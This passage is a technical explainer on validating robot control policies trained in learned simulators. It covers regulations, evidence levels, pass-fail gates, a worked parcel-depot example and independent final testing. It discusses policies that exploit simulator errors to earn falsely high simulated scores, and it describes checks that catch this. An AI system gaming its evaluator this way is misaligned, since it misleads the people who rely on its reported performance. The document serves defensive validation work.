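The articles of the EU regulation contain no such rule. They don't cover how a manufacturer trained its driving software, and none of the 35 definitions in Article 2 concerns training. The title of Part 4 refers to toolchains used in validation. NHTSA's outline of the UN draft similarly covers the tests and test environment a manufacturer uses to show that its vehicle operates safely. The outline is too short to show what the full regulation leaves out. A manufacturer relying on UN Regulation No. 185 would need to check the adopted text, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies as document WP.29/2026/137, as amended by WP.29-199-07.

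Training and testing a policy in the same simulator isn't necessarily acceptable just because a regulation or standard doesn't mention it. A manufacturer still has to show that its toolchain is credible for the purpose, and an authority could reasonably doubt this if the driving policy had spent millions of episodes learning what scores well there. The same objection arises when applicability is assessed under the ASME and FDA method. The engineers at the depot should therefore state in the context of use that the policy was trained in this simulator, so that a reviewer can raise the issue.

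Regulators use confirmatory testing to check a manufacturer's claims. According to a European Commission proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, this testing may be virtual, within the scope and capability of the toolchain. An outside assessor who reran the tests in the manufacturer's training simulator would be independent of the company, but the simulator's errors would still affect the results.

### Simulators learned from data

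The FDA's guidance covers models based on physics, known mechanisms or other first principles. MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions* reports that the guidance does not apply to standalone machine-learning or AI models. The guidance would therefore not cover a simulator like the depot's, which is fitted entirely to recordings. This exclusion neither bans nor approves learned simulators. A manufacturer could use the guidance's method, as the depot example does, but couldn't claim that the FDA had recommended it for such a model.

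The EU regulation, by contrast, refers in Recital 5 to "virtual toolchains" without distinguishing those written by engineers from those learned from data. On an ordinary reading, a learned simulator could be part of a toolchain, and the manufacturer would then have to meet the credibility requirements in Part 4. The wording does not establish that a learned simulator can satisfy those requirements.

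The documentation for a learned simulator should include its training data. The depot's reviewers would need to know that the log contains hardly any fast sideways grasps, and which episodes the engineers kept out of training. The documentation should also include software version numbers, because retraining the policy or the simulator can make an earlier comparison out of date. The EU regulation provides for an identifier covering the driving software relevant to approval. The depot would need one for the policy and another for the simulator.

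### Searching for exploited errors

The EU regulation centres testing on scenarios and defines three kinds. Nominal scenarios are reasonably foreseeable situations with no critical interactions. Critical scenarios include unexpected and very unlikely conditions, such as heavy rain or low sun that blinds the cameras. Failure scenarios involve faults in the driving system or other parts of the vehicle.

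All three describe what might happen to the vehicle, not errors in the simulator. A manufacturer could simulate thousands of rainstorms without discovering that its policy has learned to brake in a way that only works on simulated tyres. These definitions therefore call for something like the adversarial search that varies conditions around a fixed policy, but they don't by themselves require a search for falsely high simulated returns. The general ASME principle doesn't specify such a search either, although a team that replaces real safety tests with a simulator would struggle to justify that decision without one.

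An assessor can still look for exploits through confirmatory testing. Under the European Commission's proposed explanation, the assessor may choose scenarios after considering the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. Suppose the depot had such an assessor, and its safety case disclosed that the simulator had learned only from lifts at up to 0.5 metres per second, while the policy lifts at 1.5 metres per second. The assessor could ask for ten full-speed lifts on the real belt, with dummy parcels and nobody nearby.

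## Combining the checks into a deployment decision

An assessor's ten lifts would add to the evidence from gap measurements, calibration tests, an adversarial search and estimates from the log. Some of these results may be good and others bad, so the depot's engineers need a rule for deciding whether to deploy, restrict or reject the policy. In June 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues proposed a detailed protocol for organising such evidence in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*. Their protocol is designed to evaluate simulators, so a decision about one policy needs some extra requirements.

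### Declaring the use and grading the evidence

Yu and colleagues begin with a decision contract, which states what the simulator is for before anyone tests it. It specifies the task family, the class of policies, the action interface (the kind of command a policy sends), the horizon and the decision use, such as ranking policies or training them. The depot's engineers can take the task range and horizon from the depot's safety claim. They would declare training as the use, which needs much stronger evidence than ranking the old controllers. The contract has no field for a tolerated rate of harm, so the engineers add their limit of 1 damaging episode in 1,000.

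The protocol then sorts evidence into eight levels.

| Level | What it tests | Example at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Visual plausibility | The generated video looks real |
| L1 | Prediction of recorded futures | Predicted frames match held-out recordings |
| L2 | Agreement with the instruction | The arm picks up the parcel it was told to |
| L3 | Physical plausibility | Parcels don't pass through the frame |
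| L4 | Response to actions | A harder squeeze has the same effect as on the belt |
| L5 | Outcomes and rewards | Simulated drops match real ones |
| L6 | Ranking of fixed policies | The five anchors come out in the right order |
| L7 | Use in optimisation | Training in the simulator improves real sorting |

L0 to L3 describe the generated video, and good scores there don't show that the simulator can support a decision. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses three coarser levels but makes a similar distinction, calling a simulator "actionable" only if its predictions measurably improve performance on a later task.

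Researchers disagree about whether a simulator has to pass the levels in order. Yu and colleagues say it doesn't, because a simulator that predicts abstract features instead of images can be useless at L0 and still help a robot plan. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* has a separate five-level ladder for video simulators, which must pass each level before reaching the next. Yet in its test of two driving simulators, the one with better visual quality followed actions less accurately. The engineers should therefore test every level their decision depends on, but they needn't reject a simulator because of poor visual quality.

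The top level of that second ladder requires a measured correlation between simulated and real results. The depot's first simulator had a perfect correlation on the five anchors but still overrated the optimised policy by 42 points. A lower level offers better protection because it requires the simulator to give no verdict in conditions its training data didn't cover, such as fast sideways grasps. But according to the paper, no general method yet exists for detecting those conditions reliably across different kinds of robot.

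Yu and colleagues also applied their levels to the roughly forty papers in the survey that found essentially no measured exploitability gaps. The papers most often reported L1 evidence together with final policy success at L7, and only about a dozen tested rankings at L6. They counted a paper at a level if it reported any number for that level. They didn't audit every appendix, but they expect the overall pattern to hold in a recount. L1 and L7 evidence together can't show whether a policy depends on the simulator's errors.

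### Four sets of policies

The protocol calls for results on four sets of policies: behaviour, anchor, shifted and optimised. The shifted policies take different actions from those in the log but, unlike the optimised ones, were not trained in the simulator.

Shifted policies help to separate errors caused by unfamiliar actions from errors caused by optimisation. Suppose the depot's engineers write a simple controller that always grasps from the side, and the simulator's scores are too high by 10 points for the anchors, 18 for this controller and 42 for the optimised policy. Unfamiliar actions may then explain about 8 of the 32 points by which the optimised policy's error exceeds the anchors', and most of the other 24 probably come from optimisation. The split is rough because the two policies won't make exactly the same sideways grasps.

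The full protocol also requires tests that try different actions from the same starting state, which is easy in a hand-built simulator but difficult on a real arm. Yu and colleagues therefore offer a minimum version for real robots, with a few of these matched tests on tabletop tasks, closed-loop results with confidence intervals for three to five anchors, and the check on the highest-scoring action sequences mentioned earlier. They concede that a large quantitative search for exploits is still mostly impractical on real hardware. A team with very few trials should run the highest-scoring sequences first, because ranking the anchors can't show what the optimiser found.

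### What each check can catch

| Check | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Gap metrics | Wrong scores or rankings for the policies measured | Exploits used only by a policy that nobody measured |
| Calibration | Overconfident predictions where real outcomes exist | Confident errors in states nobody has tried |
| Adversarial search | Actions with falsely high simulated returns | Exploits beyond the search's budget, action limits or reward |
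| Off-policy evaluation | Poor performance that uses actions found in the log | Anything the old policy never did, and unrecorded reasons for its choices |
| Held-out rollouts | Any common failure, whatever its cause | Rare damage, and failures in conditions the trials left out |
| Paired correction | The simulator's average bias for this policy | Rare damage, and bias on cases left out of the real trials |

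The engineers should first rescore the policy on fresh simulated episodes, look for actions missing from the log and search for exploits. These checks take little effort and can give the engineers reason to reject the policy before it moves the arm. They can't justify approving it, because each depends on the simulator or on data from other policies. Of the six checks, only held-out rollouts can show that damage is rarer than 1 in 1,000 without relying on the simulator or the log, and doing so takes thousands of episodes.

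### Where agreement counts for less than it seems

Safety engineers call a case built on several lines of evidence a multi-legged argument. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright) compares the informal reasoning behind it with that behind multi-version software, in which several separately written programs do the same job. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood) relates it to the everyday advice not to put all your eggs in one basket. In both cases, the benefit depends on the parts failing for different reasons.

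Suppose two checks each miss 10% of exploits. If their misses are independent, only 1% of exploits get past both. But suppose 8% of all exploits involve fast sideways grasps, which neither check can detect because the log contains hardly any such grasps. Then at least 8% get past both, so adding the second check lowers the miss rate from 10% to 8% at best.

Several of the depot's checks overlap in this way. The training simulator, a second simulator fitted to half the log, the calibration test on logged data and the off-policy estimate all depend on what the old controller did, so agreement among them is almost no evidence about sideways grasps. If the same vision-language model judges the training episodes, the search results and the final videos, one mistake can affect all three. The gap measurement and the paired correction may be two calculations from the same real trials. Even the held-out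 trials share the log's assumption that parcels and equipment will stay the same.

*Rollback* (2026) is a published example of using the same data to fit and test a simulator. It replayed the recorded actions of eight failed real episodes of a robot task in the simulator, five times each. Between the first and last quarters of the rollout, the prediction error rose from 12.48 to 23.73 in a version not fitted to those episodes, and from 10.50 to 14.47 in the refitted version. The paper discloses that the refitting data included the eight episodes, so part of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. The automatic judge correctly reported no successes in the 40 replays, but these came from only eight real episodes. Eight independent tests without a false success would leave a 95% upper limit of 31% on the false-success rate.

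The engineers should list the data, simulator, judge and assumptions behind each check before counting two checks as separate evidence. If a single missing grasp type or faulty judge could make both checks give the wrong result, the engineers should treat their agreement as little more than one result.

### Gates or a weighted score

A gate is a pass-or-fail requirement that a good result on another check can't offset. Yu and colleagues prefer to publish a separate score for each level, but for leaderboards that need one number they suggest

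S = G₄G₅G₆(w₄S₄ + w₅S₅ + w₆S₆ + w₇S₇).

S₄ to S₇ are the scores at L4 to L7, and the w's are weights. Each G is 1 if the simulator passes that level's gate and 0 if it fails, so one failure makes the whole score zero. For robots handling objects on a table, they give these illustrative settings:

| Level | Requirement for passing the gate | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | Orders the effects of different actions correctly at least 70% of the time | 0.2 |
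| L5 | Expected calibration error for success of at most 0.15 | 0.2 |
| L6 | Ranks at least 75% of policy pairs correctly | 0.2 |
| L7 | No gate | 0.4 |

They say that neither the formula nor the thresholds come from theory, and that each field should set its own before testing.

At the depot, these gates would not reliably stop the first policy. On the five anchors, the simulator ranks every pair correctly. If the engineers use each policy's simulated success rate as its predicted chance of success, the calibration error is 0.10, so the simulator passes at L5 and L6. Adding the optimised policy lowers ranking accuracy to 87%, which still passes, and raises the calibration error to 0.153, which narrowly fails. One more anchor with a ten-point gap would reduce the error to 0.146, and the simulator would pass again. L7 covers the exploitability gap but has no gate, so a deployment decision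 needs a separate gate on the exploitability gap of the policy the engineers intend to use.

The main argument for gates is that an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose the first policy scores 0.95 on four checks and 0.58 on the fifth because of its 42-point gap. Its average is 0.88, which looks acceptable even though the policy sorts only 55% of real parcels.

Gates have drawbacks too. If a good policy has a 95% chance of passing each of six independent gates, it passes all six only 74% of the time. Near a threshold, luck in a few trials can decide whether a policy passes. Gates also don't measure how far a policy exceeds the requirement, which matters when several policies pass.

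Weighing works better for aims that the depot can reasonably trade against each other. Where safety has to be balanced against cost or performance, *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) recommends a risk assessment that compares the likelihood and severity of failures with criteria for tolerable risk. The depot's engineers could put gates on damage, the exploitability gap and a minimum sorting rate, then weigh speed against energy use among the policies that pass.

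The driverless car operator Waymo describes using both criteria and judgement. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares simulated collisions and serious injuries with acceptance criteria. Waymo may also change the scope or scale of operation after comparing these results with those of other methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes reviewing the results of all the company's methods in order and adding engineering judgement. Reviewers can use judgement to catch a problem that no gate covers, but under pressure to launch they can also use it to excuse a failure. At the depot, reviewers should be able to use judgement to block a policy that passed every gate, but not to approve one that failed.

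A gate can also take account of how large an improvement the simulator predicts. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, accept a change of policy only if

S − B − ξ > 0,

where S is the predicted advantage over the current policy, B is a limit on the simulator's error in that comparison, and ξ allows for error in estimating S. Suppose the simulator predicts an eight-point improvement in sorting, but the engineers can only show that the error is below 12 points. The change fails the test, and the rule sends them to collect more evidence about this comparison. With a predicted improvement of 20 points, the same simulator could be good enough, provided ξ is below eight points.

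Zhu and colleagues tested a gating rule of this kind on software agents. On the BFCL v4 benchmark, a small Llama model completed 69% of tasks alone, 23% when it always relied on its simulator and 78% with the gate. This is good evidence against always trusting a simulator, but the scores don't account for the extra effort that verification takes.

### Setting the limits before the trials

Engineers who have spent months on a policy can usually find a reason why a threshold it failed was too strict. Setting the thresholds in advance prevents this, as long as they are specific. "A gap of no more than 10 points" could refer to the estimate or to the top of its confidence interval, and a policy may pass on the first reading but fail on the second.

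Suppose the depot's engineers write down two sets of limits before testing either policy, one for supervised use and one for unsupervised use. Supervised use means up to 200 sturdy, low-value parcels a shift, with the arm behind a fence and a person at the stop button. Unsupervised use covers the full workload. The success limits come from a two-sided 95% interval, and the damage limit is a one-sided 95% upper limit.

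| Gate | Supervised use | Unsupervised use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability gap | Estimate of at most 10 points | Upper limit of at most 10 points |
| Sorting rate | Lower limit of at least 70% | Lower limit of at least 80%, the rate of the best old controller |
| Damaging episodes | Upper limit of at most 5% | Upper limit of at most 0.1% |

Another depot might reasonably choose different numbers. One that handles glassware would want a much lower damage limit, even for supervised use.

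### The depot's two policies

The first policy's 42-point gap is more than four times the limit, and its real sorting rate of 55% is also too low. The engineers reject it without running the damage test.

The engineers now know that the simulator overrated this policy, but not how much of the shortfall a better simulator would remove. Zhu and colleagues prove that failed episodes alone can't determine this, because the same record could come from a good training method misled by its simulator or from a poor method that would have failed even in a perfect simulator. Telling the two apart may require data on actions nobody tried, so the engineers test several grasps on similar parcels behind guards. Fast sideways grasps fail far more often than predicted, and the engineers refit the simulator with the new recordings.

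They repeat the adversarial search with its full budget, then train a second policy, which sorts 91% of parcels over many fresh simulated episodes. They freeze this policy and run 60 new real trials at the final speed and force, on parcels drawn at random from the line. The policy sorts 52 correctly, and no trial causes damaging contact.

The observed sorting rate is 86.7% (exact 95% interval 75% to 94%), an estimated four points or so below the simulated rate. If we treat the simulated rate as exact, the interval for this gap runs from −3 to 16 points. No damage occurred in 60 trials, which puts the upper limit on the damage rate at 4.9%.

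| Gate | Second policy's result | Supervised use | Unsupervised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability gap | Estimate 4 points, upper limit 16 | Pass | Fail |
| Sorting rate | Lower limit 75% | Pass | Fail |
| Damaging episodes | Upper limit 4.9% | Pass | Fail |

The second policy qualifies for supervised use. At the upper limit, it would damage about ten of the 200 parcels in a shift, which the depot has decided to accept, and the fence protects people from the arm. Under the full workload, the same rate would mean about 97 damaged parcels a shift.

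Sixty trials are far too few to support a claim of fewer than one damaging contact in 1,000 episodes. A policy that causes damage in 1 episode in 100, ten times the tolerated rate, would complete 60 trials without damage 55% of the time. The trials also don't show that the new policy sorts better than the best old controller, because a policy with a true rate of 80% would sort at least 52 of 60 correctly about 13% of the time.

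*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) illustrates how a restriction can help. It tested a mobile robot with a safety shield, a separate mechanism that uses a laser sensor to avoid obstacles. The certified success rate in simulation was 77.1%, but the robot succeeded in only 61.1% of 18 real episodes. It had no collisions with the shield on and a collision rate of 27.8% with it off. The shield seems to have prevented collisions even though the simulator overestimated success. However, with only 18 collision-free episodes, the true collision rate with the shield on could still be as high as about 15%.

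Supervised use can supply the missing evidence. If the engineers planned from the start to count the 60 trials towards the 2,995 needed for the 1 in 1,000 claim, and nothing has changed since, they need 2,935 more episodes without damage. At 200 parcels a shift, that takes about 15 shifts, with the supervisor's stops counted as before.

### What should trigger new validation

A deployment decision applies to the policy that was tested and the conditions it was tested under. In 2020, Waymo likewise described approving a specific configuration for a specific deployment. The depot's engineers should write down in advance which changes would end the approval.

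| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy, or new speed or force limits | Every gate, with new real trials |
| Refitted simulator, same policy | Gap, calibration and adversarial search |
| Wider task range, such as parcels of up to 15 kg | Real trials and calibration in the new range |
| New gripper, cameras or belt speed | Every gate, with new real trials |
| Monitored gap above 10 points | Return to supervised use, find the cause, then repeat the affected checks |

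Refitting the simulator doesn't cancel the real sorting and damage results for an unchanged policy, because they never depended on the simulator.

Monitoring has to include real outcomes. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, the policy for a ten-hero battle game repeatedly collapsed during training while its results in the simulator steadily improved. During one collapse, no measure taken inside the simulator correlated more strongly than 0.37 with real wins, in either direction. The numbers of kills and deaths in real games had correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 with real wins.

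The sample must also be large enough to avoid frequent false alarms. If the depot's true gap stays at four points and people check 60 real results a week, the measured gap would exceed ten points by chance about one week in twelve. With 400 results a week, that would happen less than once in 1,000 weeks.

If the depot expects many new versions, it needs to limit the total probability of error across all of them. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) proposes a method, Dejavu, that limits the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy, however many candidates it tests. Dejavu trains a candidate in simulation, freezes it, and uses importance sampling on real episodes from the current safe policy to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's average cost. The candidate replaces the current policy only if this bound is low enough.

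In the simplest form of the budget, the first test receives half of the total allowed error, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than the total. With a total of 5% in the depot's own test, the first version would need 3,688 episodes without damage, the second 4,786 and the third 5,478. Dejavu itself is less wasteful, because it reuses data after a refusal and passes unused error on to later tests.

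Tangri and Calliess tested the method on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately inaccurate training simulator. The method stayed within its error budget and earned more reward than the other safe methods. Like any method based on importance sampling, it would not work for the depot's sideways grasps. It also assumes that the real system never changes, so the guarantee would no longer hold if the depot fitted a new gripper.

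### Cost, and who should hold the final test

The depot's 60 trials take at most half an hour. The full 2,995 trials would take about 100 hours on a research robot that needs two minutes per trial, including the reset. The game-playing system in *Learning in Dreams* used about 46,000 real games, most of them to choose between saved versions of the policy. Running the same number of 30-second parcel episodes on one arm would take 16 days of continuous operation.

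Zhu and colleagues show that the data needed to confirm an improvement grows with the inverse square of its size, so confirming one half as large takes about four times as much data. A team may reasonably decide that a two-point gain in sorting isn't worth proving. It can't skip the same work for damage unless it also accepts a narrower use or a weaker claim.

Whoever trains the policy should not control the final test, because the results used to choose a policy can overstate how well it performs. In the game experiment, the version that looked best before the main training loop won 45% of the games used to choose it, but only 34% of games not used for any choice. At the depot, a quality inspector or outside assessor could hold the sampling plan, the inspection rules and the results until the test ends. That person should also record every attempt, including failed ones, because the number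 of attempts determines how strict the next test must be.

Secrecy keeps the engineers from using failed trials, which are also the best material for improving the policy. The assessor can release the recordings once the verdict is final. The engineers may then train on them, and the assessor draws new parcels for the next version. Yu and colleagues similarly recommend keeping some tasks and objects hidden until the final evaluation. A team too small to have a separate assessor can at least register its limits, sampling plan and stopping rule with someone outside the project before the first trial.
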